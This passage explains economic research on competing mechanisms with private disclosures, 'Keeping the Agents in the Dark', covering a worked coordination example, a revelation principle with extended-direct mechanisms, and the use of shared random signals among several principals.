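Private disclosures can also help principals coordinate. In the article's second example, there are two agents, and only agent 2 knows whether the state is L or H. Principal 2 chooses X or Y, and principal 1 chooses among four decisions. For each combination of the state and principal 2's choice, exactly one of principal 1's decisions gives both principals 10, and any other gives both a loss.

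Principal 1 therefore needs to learn both the state and principal 2's choice, and it can learn them only from the agents. If agent 2 knew principal 2's choice, it would not always be honest. The table gives its payoff in state L, assuming that principal 1 correctly learns what principal 2 has chosen:

| Agent 2's report in state L | Principal 2 chooses X | Principal 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| "L" | 3 | 7.5 |
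| "H" | 5 | 3.5 |

If agent 2 knew that principal 2 had chosen X, it would report "H". If it knows only that X has probability 2/3, either report gives it an expected payoff of 4.5, so it is willing to report honestly.

Principal 2 can tell principal 1 its choice through the agents without letting either agent learn it. It sends each agent the number 1 or 2, and it chooses X if the numbers match and Y if they differ. It draws the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2) with probability 1/3 each, and (1, 2) and (2, 1) with probability 1/6 each. Whichever number an agent receives, it still thinks that X has probability 2/3. The agents report their numbers to principal 1, who compares them to learn the choice. Neither agent can gain by misreporting its number, and both principals always get 10.

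*Keeping the Agents in the Dark* proves that without private disclosures, no equilibrium gives the principals 10, even if they use universal mechanisms. Epstein and Peters's language therefore misses some outcomes that principals can reach by telling agents different things. Private disclosures also remove some equilibria, as the first example shows, so neither set of equilibrium outcomes contains the other.

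### Truthful reports of types and signals

Attar and colleagues then prove a new revelation principle for games with private disclosures, at least two principals and at least two agents. Each principal offers an extended-direct mechanism, which works as follows:

1. The principal draws a signal for each agent, a number between 0 and 1, and sends it privately.
2. Each agent reports its type and the signals it has received from the other principals. Together, these make up its extended type.
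3. The principal makes a decision, possibly by lottery, based on the signals it sent and the reports it received.

Any equilibrium outcome of a game with private disclosures and sufficiently rich messages is also an equilibrium outcome of this game. The principals do not randomise over mechanisms, and the agents report their extended types truthfully as long as no principal deviates. In the second example, the signals were the numbers 1 and 2.

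An agent does not have to describe the other principals' mechanisms as long as those principals offer what everyone expects. If one of them deviates, the agents can report to the other principals numbers that could not be real signals. Those principals read the numbers as a code for the messages the agents would have sent in the original game, including those that trigger a punishment. The revelation principle therefore guarantees truthful reports only when no principal has deviated.

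In the original game, agents may randomise over their messages, and an agent may use a single random draw in choosing what to tell several principals. The new mechanisms reproduce this with signals. Each principal sends the agent a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent passes the numbers on. Every principal adds them and keeps only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is uniform as long as at least one principal draws its number uniformly and independently, so no single principal can influence it. All the principals can then use the result to choose the same random message on the agent's behalf.

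The paper also shows that further rounds of communication neither add nor remove equilibrium outcomes, under a technical limit on how complex the agents' strategies can be. A single round can replace a long exchange if each agent reports a complete plan for what it would have said at every stage. The principals then need a shared random number to stand in for the later signals, and no agent may learn this number before reporting. The principals divide the number into parts and send different parts to different agents. A single agent would receive all the parts and could work out the number.
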